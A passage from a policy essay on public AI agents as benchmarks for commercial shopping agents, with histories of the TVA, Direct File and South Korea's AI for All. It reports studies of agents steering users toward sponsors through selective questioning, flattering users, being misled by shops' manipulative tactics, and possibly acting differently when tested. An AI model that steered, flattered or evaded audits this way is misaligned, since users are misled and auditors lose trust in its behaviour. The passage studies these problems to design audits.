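Here c̄ and R̄ are the other companies' average unit cost and average spending, and q(c̄) is the amount the company sells at price c̄. The company cannot change c̄ or R̄, so it keeps every pound it saves. It cuts costs until another pound of spending would save only a pound, which is also the best point for society. Shleifer extends the rule to companies that differ in ways the regulator can observe, and compares it to Medicare's fixed payments to hospitals for each type of case.

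A public agent that takes no commission would give regulators a comparison from outside the industry. Regulators could instead compare each commercial agent with the industry average, but that would only expose companies whose agents are more biased than the rest. If all the agents take commission from the same shops and steer customers to them, the average includes that bias and no company stands out.

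### The Tennessee Valley Authority

American reformers wanted an outside comparison of this kind for electricity. In his *Campaign Address in Portland, Oregon on Public Utilities* (1932), Franklin Roosevelt complained that power companies had often picked the members of the commissions that regulated them. He promised that federal dams in four corners of the country would be "a national yardstick to prevent extortion against the public". He also defended the right of any town to build its own power system, which he called a "birch rod" in the cupboard. Comparison with the federal dams would show people that they were paying too much, and the threat of a town-owned system would give companies a reason to respond. Welton's *Yardsticking It to the Man, Then and Now* describes a similar theory, in which private utilities that fell short would improve or lose their business to public ones.

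Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 and told it to charge the lowest possible rates. *Power and Politics in the Tennessee Valley* (Neuburger, 2024) reports that the TVA's first rates were too low to cover its costs with the few customers it had. Its economists correctly expected low prices to increase demand until the rates covered costs. At first, though, the yardstick was based more on a forecast than on measured costs. Neuburger quotes one historian who calls the value that the TVA put on its first dam "essentially arbitrary", and an older study that defends the rates as based on real operating data.

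TIME's *T. V. A. Rates* reported that private companies thought it unfair to compare their prices with those of subsidised plants that escaped taxes, interest and depreciation. The TVA did make payments in lieu of tax, but in the year to June 1936 these came to 3.9 percent of its electricity revenue, while three neighbouring private companies paid between 10.6 and 16.8 percent. Those companies also spent about a fifth to a quarter of their revenue on interest, while the TVA paid no interest.

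The cost of the dams was harder to assign because they also controlled floods and made the river navigable. The TVA's chairman, Arthur Morgan, accused a fellow director of wanting to charge most of the cost to those other purposes, which would make the yardstick a "subterfuge". In 1938, after Morgan's removal, the TVA published its method. TIME reported that three dams had cost $94.1 million and that the TVA charged 52 percent of this to power. That share included everything the TVA had spent specifically on power, plus 40 percent of the costs that all the purposes shared. There is no correct way to divide the shared costs, and if the TVA had charged 70 percent of them to power, power's portion of the total would have been 73 percent.

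The TVA's wholesale rates were 60 percent of those charged by private companies, and TIME inferred that the companies could undersell the TVA if they too could write off about half their capital. That goes too far, because writing off capital would not reduce a company's wages or fuel bills. But because the TVA had written off so much capital, its low price could not prove that a private company was overcharging.

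Private prices fell where the TVA sold power. TIME reported that a court in Chattanooga found that companies there had to lower their rates to compete. Emmons (1993), in *Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and the Power of Competition*, concluded that Roosevelt's policy of direct and indirect competition worked better than ordinary monopoly regulation. Emmons (1997) found that regulation, public ownership and competition had all reduced electricity prices, using data from larger American cities in 1930 and 1942. This is good evidence that public competition can push private prices down, but much weaker evidence that public rates can serve as a yardstick for judging private ones. Neuburger cites a 1984 appeals court opinion that treats the yardstick as something of a failure because utilities' rates are so hard to compare. By then the TVA had replaced the private companies in its region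 and become a monopoly itself.

Comparing the agents' advice avoids most of the accounting problem, because a £27 broadband plan is cheaper than a £31 one even if taxpayers fund the public agent entirely. The subsidy would distort the comparison only if it paid for much longer searches than a commercial agent could afford.

### An audit, step by step

An audit of a commercial agent could have four steps.

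1. The auditor writes requests that have a right answer. A broadband request might give an address, a minimum speed and a maximum contract length, and ask for the cheapest plan that qualifies.
2. The auditor sends each request to both agents at the same time. Models answer differently from one attempt to the next, so the auditor repeats each request several times.
3. The auditor works out what each recommended plan would cost the user, including set-up fees, and subtracts the cost of the best plan on offer.
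4. The auditor sends the commercial agent the same requests without a sponsor, which means no payment and no instruction to favour anyone, and leaves everything else unchanged.

Suppose 1,000 broadband requests give these averages.

| | Monthly cost | Excess over the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best available plan | £27.00 | £0 |
| Public agent's choice | £28.00 | £1.00 |
| Commercial agent's choice, without a sponsor | £30.50 | £3.50 |
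| Commercial agent's choice, with a sponsor | £31.00 | £4.00 |

The commercial agent costs its users £3 a month more than the public one, but only £0.50 of this gap is due to sponsorship. The other £2.50 remains when there are no sponsors, perhaps because the agent searches less thoroughly or overlooks set-up fees. Blaming the whole £3 on steering would therefore exaggerate its effect sixfold. Banning sponsorship would save each user £6 a year, while making the commercial agent as competent as the public one would save £30.

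The £0.50 could also be too low, because it measures only the effect of adding one sponsor. If the agent earns a percentage from every broadband company, it has a reason to recommend expensive plans even without a sponsor, and some of the £2.50 may come from that. The agent's operator may also have trained its model on past sales, and deleting an instruction would not undo that training.

The measured average also depends on chance. If the sponsor's effect varies between requests with a standard deviation of £8, an average of £0.50 measured over 1,000 requests has a margin of error of about £0.50 either way, so the true average could be anything from almost nothing to £1. Halving that margin takes four times as many requests. A small average can also include serious harm to a few people, since £0.50 might mean that one user in twenty pays £10 too much. The models that Wu and colleagues tested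 favoured sponsors more often when the customer seemed rich, so an auditor should vary the customers as well as the products.

### When the shop does the steering

Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) used the same with-and-without design in *CAVEAT* to study how online shops steer AI agents. They built nine simulated marketplaces and gave agents shopping tasks with a single best product. Each task had two versions with identical products and prices, but in one the marketplace used tactics such as sponsored placement, late fees and false urgency to promote other products. Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6 percent of the time in the neutral version and 17.3 percent of the time in the version with these tactics.

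A public agent would visit the same shops and could be misled by the same tactics. If both agents overpaid by £5 because of how a shop ranked its products, the difference between their overpayments would be zero. The auditor therefore needs to find the best option independently, ideally from a complete list of offers like the one Australia's energy regulator holds. Where no such list exists, as with hotels or plumbers, the auditor can use the best option that either agent found, though this will make both look better than they are.

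Differences in skill can also look like steering. In a harder test with 2,112 products per task, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best product in 90 percent of neutral trials and in none of 50 trials with the shop's tactics on. It never looked past the first of 88 pages of results. When Li and colleagues made it specify the user's objective before browsing and check its decision before buying, its success rate rose to 80 percent. If a public agent had those checks and a commercial one didn't, the gap between them could be huge even if nobody had paid for steering.

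### What the audit could miss

Many requests have no single right answer because people want different things. Li and colleagues asked for products that did well on two qualities, such as low weight and long battery life, without ranking them. In 86 of 100 trials, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the product that, of those it had inspected, was best on the quality mentioned first. Auditors should therefore vary the wording. They also have to decide how much a lighter laptop is worth, which has no correct answer, just as the TVA's accountants had none for the dams. Restricting the audit to requests like "the cheapest plan that qualifies" avoids this problem but leaves out many purchases where advice matters most.

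An agent can also steer users through the questions it asks. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives the example of two pairs of headphones with equal battery life. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, but the other is much better on a third quality. The agent asks whether the user cares more about comfort or battery life, and the user truthfully answers comfort. The agent then recommends the sponsored pair, even if the user cares most about the third quality, which the agent never mentioned.

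Li tested this with simulated users whose preferences were fixed in advance. Telling the questioning model to leave out the rival's main strength raised the share of sponsored choices from 40 to 70 percent. Telling it only that the platform would benefit had no effect. A second model rated every recommendation in 20 of the one-sided conversations as consistent with what the user had said, though it also flagged that the questions left something out. An auditor therefore needs to score the whole conversation and use test customers who answer follow-up questions from fixed preferences, because with real customers the auditor would not know about preferences they were never asked about.

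The products an agent shows beside its recommendation matter too. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) points out that an assistant can rank the best option first and still lead the user to choose a worse one displayed beside it. An audit that scored only the top recommendation would miss this. Detecting it requires trials with people, which cost far more than automated requests.

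Test accounts lack the history of real ones. An agent that has read someone's email for a year may know that they never compare prices, but it can learn almost nothing from a new account. Auditors can give their accounts invented histories or ask volunteers to share real ones. The agent or its operator may also recognise a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An account that asks for broadband at 40 addresses and never buys any would be easier to spot than an emissions test. The best protection is to compare the test results with the company's records of real sales, because steering that appears only in the records suggests that the company treats the tests differently.

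### France's compar:IA

The French government already runs a public service that compares commercial models without advising consumers. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A visitor types any question and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can vote for the better answer, and then sees which models wrote the two answers and an estimate of the energy each used. The culture ministry and the state's digital directorate have run the site since October 2024. By 7 February 2026 it offered 104 models and had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, most of which it publishes.

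The service turns votes into a public ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength s so that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A model with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 in three-quarters of votes. Termignon and colleagues warn that voters choose whether to take part, that many are probably especially interested in AI, and that people may favour long or confident answers.

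This ranking would detect steering poorly because it measures which answers people like. In the hidden-advertisement experiment by Tang, Sun and colleagues, participants preferred the answers that contained the advertisements. compar:IA also reaches models through the APIs that companies sell to software developers, so it does not test the consumer apps where companies earn money from advertising and commission. And because compar:IA may publish what people type, few people will ask it about their debts.

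It does show that a government can run a popular comparison service without building a model or an agent. Termignon and colleagues expect more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through a national digital-skills programme. A similar site could show users two agents' recommendations for the same purchase, let them vote for the better one, and then reveal the full price and any commission.

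### Could a regulator do this alone?

A regulator with legal access to a company's systems could itself test the agent with and without a sponsor, as it might do to enforce a fiduciary duty. If sellers also had to give the regulator their offers, it would know in the broadband example both that sponsorship costs £0.50 and that the commercial agent's recommendation is £4 worse than the best plan.

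The regulator would lack only the £28, which indicates how well an agent without a conflict of interest can do. It could get this figure by running its own agent, with no outside users. Sending 1,000 requests five times each to the regulator's agent and to both versions of the commercial one would take 15,000 runs. At a hypothetical £1 a run, this would cost £15,000, far less than serving the public.

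Companies can fight data requests in court for years, and they control the unsponsored versions of their agents that a regulator would need for comparison. A public agent allows a rough comparison without their cooperation, which gives some protection against the problem Roosevelt complained of, a regulator captured by the industry. It would also receive real requests, which users could agree to share and which companies would find harder to anticipate than an auditor's. Its staff would learn quickly when a shop blocked it or changed its checkout, whereas an agent used only for testing could fall behind unnoticed and make commercial agents look better than they are.

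If the only goal is to measure bias, a regulator is better suited to the task than a public agent, provided it can get the data. Using a regulator would cost less, and it could tell whether a commercial agent's bad recommendations result from payments or incompetence, which cannot be determined by comparing two agents from the outside. If a public agent supplies the benchmark, a separate body should do the scoring, since the public agent's operator would benefit from making its rivals look bad.

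Publishing the results might not change much if users don't leave biased agents. A regulator could give the comparison legal force, as Uruguay did when it capped pension fees at one and a half times the lowest in the market. It might, for example, forbid commercial agents to miss the best plan by more than twice as much as the public agent does. In the broadband example, the limit would be £2, and the commercial agent would have to halve its £4 excess. But if the public agent missed the best plan by £2, the limit would rise to £4 and the commercial agent could carry on as before.

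## Can a public body build a good enough agent and keep it running?

A public agent can compete with commercial ones, or serve as a benchmark for them, only if it is nearly as good as they are and its funding lasts. In the steering model, a public agent worth £35 a year less to users than the company's had no effect. South Korea is about to launch the nearest thing to a national public agent. Switzerland, New York City, Britain and the US tax agency have each tried to provide part of such a service.

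### South Korea's AI for All

South Korea plans to launch AI for All, a free AI service for its whole population, on 15 December 2026. Three groups of companies have built competing versions. The phone companies SK Telecom and KT each lead a group, and Kakao, which runs the country's dominant messaging app, leads the third. The groups were making final checks on 2 December, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

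The government pays for much of the computing, but the companies run the services and hold the users' data. *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (Koh, 2026) lists two aims for the project, reducing reliance on foreign AI and narrowing the digital divide. Neither is to discipline agents with conflicts of interest. Pranab Baruah, a technology policy expert quoted in *Can AI be a public utility?* (Han, 2026), calls the project "essentially an industrial policy".

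Baruah was referring to the rules on which models the companies may use. Korean models that their developers trained independently must make up at least 50 percent of usage, and Korean models from other companies at least 30 percent. The quotas can overlap, so a company using other firms' Korean models for half its traffic would meet both, according to an official quoted by Ahn (2026) in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스*. Companies may use foreign models only for work that Korean ones can't easily do, such as difficult reasoning. The ministry was considering measuring the shares by how much text each model produces. A company could then meet the quotas by using Korean models for easy questions and foreign models for the hardest ones, so the quotas may lower quality less than they appear to.

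The project's terms may also have deterred its most obvious partner. Naver, South Korea's largest online platform, has its own model but did not join. Nam's *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (2026) says that Naver was reportedly worried about the tight schedule and the requirement to use other companies' models, which would bring little return on its investment.

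The ministry chose the three groups from six applicants. Kim (2026), in *전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다*, reports that the ministry gave up to 50 points for accessibility and plans to win users, 30 for quality, stability and security, and 20 for helping the Korean AI industry. One reason to give reach more weight than quality is that impartial advice services have often failed because few people used them. These companies already reach nearly every household, and SK Telecom's version will work by ordinary phone call and text message, which should help older people who avoid apps. The risk is that people will try a mediocre service once and go back to ChatGPT.

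### Advertising, partners and wrong advice

The basic chatbot and the agent for public services must be free and unlimited. Ahn reports that the companies may show advertising or charge fees for specialised or advanced features. KT's partners include the fashion shop Musinsa, the property site Zigbang and the price-comparison site Danawa. *전화·포털·카톡 'AI비서' 3사 승부* (Choi and Yoon, 2026) describes KT's plan to let people compare products and look for clothes and homes in a single conversation, and Kakao's plan to let them shop, book and pay in its messaging app.

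An assistant that helps someone choose a coat while partnered with a clothes shop has much the same conflict of interest as Amazon's Rufus. Nobody has shown that any of the three services will steer its users, and KT's may well recommend other shops. But a service that can earn money from what it recommends is closer to a subsidised commercial agent than to a public one. Since the government pays for the chips, it could refuse to fund any service that takes advertising or commission, or require each service to keep a log of the options it found.

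A dispute about wrong advice may lead to something like that log. In October an opposition member of parliament, Kim Jang-gyeom, gave the example of a user who loses money because the service wrongly explains how to claim the basic pension. Each service combines several companies and several models, so it might be unclear who has to pay. Seo (2026) reports in *정부, '모두의 AI' 피해 책임 '이용약관'에 명시 추진* that the ministry plans to discuss terms of use under which the companies would investigate complaints and handle compensation. The ministry is also considering giving users access to the records they need to prove harm, which Kim wants the law to guarantee. Such records could also reveal steering if they listed every option the agent found.

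### How many people the chips could serve

In 2026 the government is giving the three groups a total of 512 Nvidia B200 chips. Whether that is enough depends on how people use the service. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, estimates how many people 256 chips could serve, which would have been each company's share if the ministry had chosen two.

Nvidia's own tests suggest that one B200 can produce about 10,000 tokens a second with a medium-sized model of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). So 256 chips produce 2.56 million tokens a second, or about 221 billion a day. Nam assumes that each user asks four questions a day and gets 500 tokens in reply to each, which makes 2,000 tokens per user. At that rate the chips could serve 111 million people if demand were perfectly even. Nam also assumes that demand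 at the busiest time is six times the average, which leaves a capacity of

256 × 10,000 × 86,400 / (2,000 × 6) ≈ 18.4 million users a day

About 23 million South Koreans use generative AI, and most already have a foreign chatbot, so this looks like more than enough. But Nam warns that the calculation depends on short questions and a small, efficient model. SK Telecom's main model, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters, almost ten times as many as the model in the calculation.

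Agents also use far more computing power than chatbots. An agent that compares flights has to read pages, plan, and check its work, and it may produce many thousands of tokens that the user never sees. The table extends Nam's method to an agent that does one task a day for each user, at a hypothetical 50,000 tokens per task. The last row assumes a large model that runs at a tenth of the speed.

| Daily use per person | Users a day on 512 chips (2026) | Users a day on 2,000 chips (planned for 2027) |
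|---|---|---|
| Four short questions | 37 million | 144 million |
| One agent task | 1.5 million | 5.8 million |
| One agent task, slower model | 150,000 | 580,000 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because many very large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Still, chips that could run a chatbot for the whole country might run an agent for only a small part of the population. A public body that promised unlimited use would have to ration the service or keep finding more money.

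### Who pays after the launch

The government has set aside 250 billion won (roughly $170 million) for AI for All in 2027. In Ahn's *'모두의 AI' 하나로 묶일까* (2026), an official breaks this down into about 170 billion for renting some 2,000 B200 chips, 30 billion split equally among the three groups, and 50 billion for developing more agents. Each group hopes for around five million monthly users by the end of 2026. If all three succeeded and no one used more than one service, the 2027 budget would be about 17,000 won per user, or less than $12 a year, compared with $240 for ChatGPT Plus. The comparison favors the public service, because the companies also contribute their own money and most use will be chat, but it suggests that a rich country can afford a basic public assistant.

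The ministry will probably give most of the chips to the services that people use most, once it has seen usage figures in about March. This gives the companies a reason to make something people like, which a fixed grant would not. However, a service that solves a problem in one short reply uses less computing than one that keeps people talking. If the ministry measures activity and not results, it will reward services for keeping people talking, as advertising does.

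The president and his science minister seem to disagree about whether the service should be free. At a cabinet meeting on 1 December, according to Kim's *李대통령 "모두의 AI 무료 제공 반대"* (2026), President Lee Jae-myung said that free provision was not very desirable and asked ministers to consider giving people vouchers instead, so that companies chosen by more people would earn more. He also proposed a "data dividend" for people whose use helps to improve Korean AI. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had just presented free access as the service's main advantage, and he promised it again the next day. Vouchers would make the companies compete for users, but not necessarily on honesty, since it is hard for users to notice when they are being steered.

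Few people would pay the difference themselves. Yoon (2026), in *무료 AI에서 돈 버는 AI로*, reports a survey of 1,000 adults in which only 24.7 percent said they would pay for advanced features. Almost 70 percent said they were interested partly because it was free. The survey included no one over 59, so it missed many of the older people the project is meant to reach. SK Telecom hopes to cut costs by sending simple requests to smaller models, and to earn money later from specialist services and partners.

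The government does not intend to fund the project indefinitely. In Choi (2026), *靑 김용범 "모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보*, the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, describes the state's role as helping the market past its first obstacles and then stepping back. If the state steps back and users still won't pay, the companies will have to rely more on advertisers and sellers, and the publicly funded project could end up adding three more agents with conflicts of interest.

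### What Switzerland built

Switzerland has gone furthest in building a model that outsiders can inspect. ETH Zurich and EPFL, both public universities, released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. They published its training data and methods as well as the model itself. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters, and they trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages.

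Apertus performed about as well on general tests as Meta's Llama 3.1, which had come out more than a year earlier. This was a respectable result for universities, but a personal agent needs other skills, such as using a website's checkout and recovering when a page fails to load. The first release was not intended as a consumer product, and it handled only text, so it couldn't process screenshots of web pages.

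A separate nonprofit project, Public AI, runs Apertus for the public through a free website, alongside other countries' public models. Cloud companies and research centres donate much of the computing power. These donations partly solve a problem that Tan and colleagues describe, in which a government pays to train a model and then nobody pays to run it. Donations are a risky way to support an agent, though. If a cloud company stopped donating, people who relied on the agent to pay their bills would lose it, and a donor that also sells things online would have some influence over the agent.

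### Renting a model in New York and Britain

Most public bodies that want an assistant rent a commercial model and connect it to their own information. New York City did this with Microsoft's AI service in October 2023, when it launched a chatbot on its MyCity website to help business owners with the city's rules.

In March 2024 journalists at The Markup asked the chatbot about those rules and found that it often gave illegal advice. It said that landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers, that an employer could take a share of workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash. The city added warnings and kept the service running. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it unusable and said he would shut it down to save money.

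The chatbot favoured landlords because it got the law wrong, not because anyone had paid for that. The Canadian financial advisers made a similar mistake when they sincerely recommended bad funds. Such mistakes can do more harm when they come from an official service than from a commercial one, because people reasonably expect a city to know its own laws. Warning users that answers may be wrong makes the service much less useful, since a business owner who has to check every answer could read the rules instead.

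Britain has been slower and more careful. Its Government Digital Service began testing a chatbot for GOV.UK, the main government website, in 2023. Most people in the first trial found the answers useful, but the team reported that the answers were not as accurate as people expect from the site, and it did not release the chatbot to everyone. The team began a larger trial for small businesses in late 2024. Both trials used OpenAI's models.

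In January 2026 the government announced that it would build a more capable assistant with Anthropic, starting with help for job seekers. The assistant is meant to remember what users have told it and guide them through several services. Anthropic's engineers work alongside civil servants, partly so that the government can later maintain the system itself. The government will still depend on a supplier, which is the danger Sitaraman and Pascal stress. But a team that has learned to test one company's model is better able to replace it with another's.

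By being cautious, the British team avoided an embarrassment like New York's, but it took more than two years to get from a first trial to a plan for an assistant that does more than answer questions. In that time, companies moved from offering chatbots to offering agents that shop.

### How far behind commercial agents they are

AI for All will start well behind the best commercial agents in what it can do. Dots and Muse can already act for their users, but the Korean services will begin mainly as chatbots. Choi and Yoon report that specialised agents for tasks such as booking train tickets will follow in 2027. If that schedule holds, the gap in basic functions is several months to a year, though the commercial agents will improve in the meantime.

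The gap in quality is harder to judge. Bae says the Korean services now perform at least 90 percent as well as paid foreign ones, but Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the AI company 42Maru, told Kim in August that Korean models were not yet ready to compete with foreign ones. Kakao's Kim Se-ung admitted in September that it might be hard to beat American tools on performance alone, and said his company would aim for convenience instead.

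Even if Bae is right, 90 percent might leave a large gap for an agent. Suppose that booking a trip takes 20 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes about 82 percent of its bookings (0.99²⁰). One that gets each step right 98 percent of the time completes only 67 percent, so it fails nearly twice as often. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which narrows the difference, but small weaknesses still add up over long tasks.

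A public agent has an advantage in government services, because governments hold the records and run the systems that people need for taxes, benefits and permits, and can open these to their own agent first. Commercial agents may find that access hard to match. According to Kim, 27 South Korean public bodies plan to offer 46 AI services through AI for All, including tax advice and official certificates. SK Telecom's service should be able to issue 83 kinds of certificate.

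But steering is mostly a problem in shopping, travel and finance, where governments have no such advantage. A public agent that is excellent at tax forms and poor at finding flights would be useful, but it would put little pressure on Muse. It might still win people's trust by handling official business and then offer to check their purchases. A public body could also close most of the gap in quality by renting one of the best models. It would then have to compete mainly on design, access to sellers and how much computing it could afford.

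### Direct File

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), built Direct File, a free website where people could file their federal tax returns. It worked well but was still discontinued. Direct File was ordinary software that asked a series of questions, not an AI agent, but it competed with companies that had strong reasons to steer their customers towards paid products.

Americans usually have to work out their own tax, and many pay for help. In 2002 the IRS agreed not to build a competing service if the companies that sell tax software offered free versions to most taxpayers with low and middle incomes. The free versions were hard to find. In 2019 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Intuit, which makes the market leader, TurboTax, had added code that hid its free page from search engines. A government inspector estimated that more than 14 million people who qualified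 for a free version might have paid that year. The IRS then dropped its promise not to compete. The two largest companies, H&R Block and Intuit, left the programme soon afterwards. In 2022 Intuit agreed to pay $141 million to settle claims by all fifty states that it had misled people into paying.

Congress gave the IRS $15 million in 2022 to study running its own free tax-filing service, and the agency tested a version in 12 states in 2024. The test version accepted only simple returns, mainly from people with wages and no complicated deductions. In 2025 the IRS extended the service to 25 states and more kinds of income, and began filling in some information it already had.

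| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| States | 12 | 25 |
| Taxpayers eligible (IRS estimates) | About 19 million | More than 30 million |
| Returns accepted | 140,803 | 296,531 |
| Surveyed users who rated it excellent or above average | 90% | 94% |
| Cost | $24.6 million | $41 million |
| Cost per return | $175 | $138 |

People who finished their returns with IRS Direct File liked it, though the ratings leave out those who gave up or found that they didn't qualify. In the first year, about 420,000 people logged in and a third of them filed. Fewer than 1 percent of eligible taxpayers filed with it in either year. Many had already filed when the trial opened fully in March 2024, others had never heard of it, and previous TurboTax users could reuse last year's information there.

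The Treasury later argued against Direct File by citing its cost per return, which looked high next to commercial products. Most of the money in 2024 went on building the service. The IRS put the cost of operating it, including customer support and computing, at $2.4 million, or about $17 per return. If five million people had used the same service at $17 each, the average total cost per return would have fallen to about $21. An AI agent's average cost would fall less as use grew, because every task uses a noticeable amount of computing power.

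There is no good evidence that Direct File made commercial tax software cheaper or more honest. It handled about 0.2 percent of all individual returns, far less than the 4 percent of sales that Chile's public pharmacies had, and Intuit's revenue from consumer tax products grew by about 10 percent in the financial year that included Direct File's second season. Investors seemed to worry more about what a public service might become. Intuit's shares fell by around 5 percent in a day in November 2024, after news that advisers to President-elect Donald Trump had discussed a free government tax app. A small public option may therefore worry companies if they expect it to grow, but only while they think the government is serious about it.

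Intuit called Direct File "a solution in search of a problem", and the industry lobbied against it from the start. Opponents in Congress argued that the IRS had no authority to build it, that free commercial versions already existed, and that an agency that collects taxes shouldn't also prepare people's returns. The last objection deserves an answer because it concerns whose interests the service would serve. The objection about free versions is weaker, given what had happened to them.

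In the spring of 2025, during Direct File's second season, the Trump administration decided to end it. In July a new tax law paid for a task force to study replacements, and in November the IRS told the states that the service would not be available in 2026. The administration cited low use and high costs, and preferred to improve the free filing services that companies offer. Direct File's supporters blamed lobbying. Both explanations could be true, because low use made Direct File much easier to cancel.

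### What political survival takes

No law required the IRS to offer Direct File, so the administration could end it without a vote in Congress. The mayor of New York could close the MyCity chatbot on his own. AI for All depends heavily on President Lee, whose single term ends in 2030. Public services that have lasted longer usually had a firmer legal basis. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority by statute, and Britain's NEST is based on pensions legislation and charges its members, so both can continue without the active support of each new government.

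A service is also safer when many people use it. Chilean mayors copied the first public pharmacy because it was popular with voters. Few Americans noticed when Direct File ended. Each of its users lost perhaps a hundred dollars and an afternoon, while the tax software companies had billions of dollars in revenue to protect. The companies behind commercial agents would have far more at stake than the tax software companies did, and a public agent that worked would first threaten their business with their most profitable customers.

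A public body has to choose between starting small and launching to everyone, and both have drawbacks. The IRS started with simple returns in a few states, which kept quality high but left the service with few defenders when the government changed. South Korea is starting with everybody, which should create millions of users quickly but exposes them all to any early mistakes. New York launched to the public before its chatbot was accurate, and the service won no support. A sensible compromise might be to offer everyone a narrow service, such as finding unclaimed benefits or comparing broadband plans, and add harder tasks only when the agent does the easy ones reliably.

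A cancelled project is easier to revive when the public owns the work. The IRS published most of Direct File's code in 2025, and some of the people who built it went on to work on free tax filing outside government. A later administration could reuse the code, though it would have to hire a new team, update the tax rules and persuade people to trust a service that had been cancelled before.

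## Would a public agent stay loyal to its user?

Opponents of Direct File argued that an agency that collects taxes should not also prepare people's returns. The objection applies to much more than tax, because a government also pays benefits, fights court cases and wants to win elections. In each of these roles, it can gain from advice that is worse for the person who asked. A public agent that takes no commission would still have no reason to prefer one airline to another.

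### When the user's opponent is the state

Suppose a million people use a ministry's agent to manage their benefits, and the ministry wrongly denies 5 percent of them an average of £2,000 a year. The ministry saves £100 million a year if none of them appeal. If the agent helped half of them appeal and win, the ministry would lose £50 million of that each year. This gives the ministry a conflict of interest much like the one that commission gives Meta. Leaving appeals off the agent's list of tasks would be enough to protect the savings, even if no official told the agent to keep quiet.

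Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a public agent could fail its user. From 2015 the government checked welfare payments against tax records by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone had no work for 13 fortnights and then earned A$2,000 in each of the next 13, the software calculated that she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and the government demanded that she repay benefits that were rightly hers. It claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people before it conceded in court, in 2019, that a debt of this kind was unlawful. Members of the appeals tribunal had been ruling this way since 2017. The department didn't challenge their rulings, which could have produced a published decision, so most people with similar debts never heard about the rulings. An agent that relied on the department's guidance would probably have explained how to pay the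 debt in instalments, not that it might be unlawful.

Governments sometimes pay for people to oppose them, as with public defenders, but legislators can find this hard to tolerate. In 1996 the US Congress barred lawyers funded by the federal Legal Services Corporation from arguing that a welfare law was invalid when they represented someone seeking benefits. The Supreme Court struck down this restriction in 2001 by five votes to four, reasoning that a lawyer speaks for the client, not the government. A court might not extend that reasoning to an AI agent run by a ministry, whose advice looks more like the government's own speech. The law that creates a public agent should therefore say that the agent acts for the user in disputes with the state.

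Even that would not protect the service from cuts. Britain removed most welfare cases from legal aid in 2013, and the number of people getting legal aid for these cases fell by more than 99 percent, although no rule limited what their lawyers could argue.

### Help that people did not ask for

Officials may also sincerely want something for people that those people don't want for themselves. An employment ministry wants claimants in work quickly, so its agent might rank a warehouse job that starts on Monday above a course that leads to better pay in three years. A health ministry's agent might refuse to look for the cheapest cigarettes. Such advice can be right, but confident official advice can also leave people worse off, as Sweden's campaign for active pension choice showed.

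A reasonable rule would let the agent add official advice but not hide or reorder options because of it. If a user asked for cigarettes, the agent would find them and mention the free service that helps people stop smoking. The rule works less well for a gambler who asks the agent to arrange another loan. People could set their own limits in advance, as some already do with gambling sites, though those who most need a limit may not set one.

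Operators rewarded for usage, like South Korea's, can also gain users by telling people what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users, and said the company had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. A flattering public agent might tell someone that a hopeless appeal was strong. A ministry could instead pay operators for results, such as benefits secured or forms accepted, but they would then have a reason to favour easy cases.

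### How states shape what models say

Governments already influence models, including ones they don't run. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced how news that the Chinese state scripts or curates ends up in AI answers. The study compared this news with the Chinese part of a large public training set and found long shared passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the total. That is about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of the material by blocking those sites.

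The researchers then trained Llama 2, an open-weight model, on more of the scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect in the same direction.

Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models by asking them the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of unlabelled answers from GPT-3.5 and judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose it about half the time. The researchers also studied 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably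 in the local language than in English.

These models are now old, but one of the researchers, Solomon Messing, repeated the main tests on 2026 models and found the same pattern. The correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, and the newer models could complete more phrases from state media almost word for word.

The comparison between countries does not prove that state media caused the difference, and none of these tests included questions about a user's own tax or benefits. Commercial agents also learn from the same text, so the influence of state media is no reason to prefer them. Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest in languages that have little training text and are spoken mainly in one country. A public agent for a small country with a controlled press would therefore be at particular risk.

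Developers can try to filter state propaganda out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose builders did this with Russian propaganda, and cites the list of Russian-linked sites that Latvia's media regulator has restricted. This seems sensible, but it relies on one government's judgement to limit another's influence.

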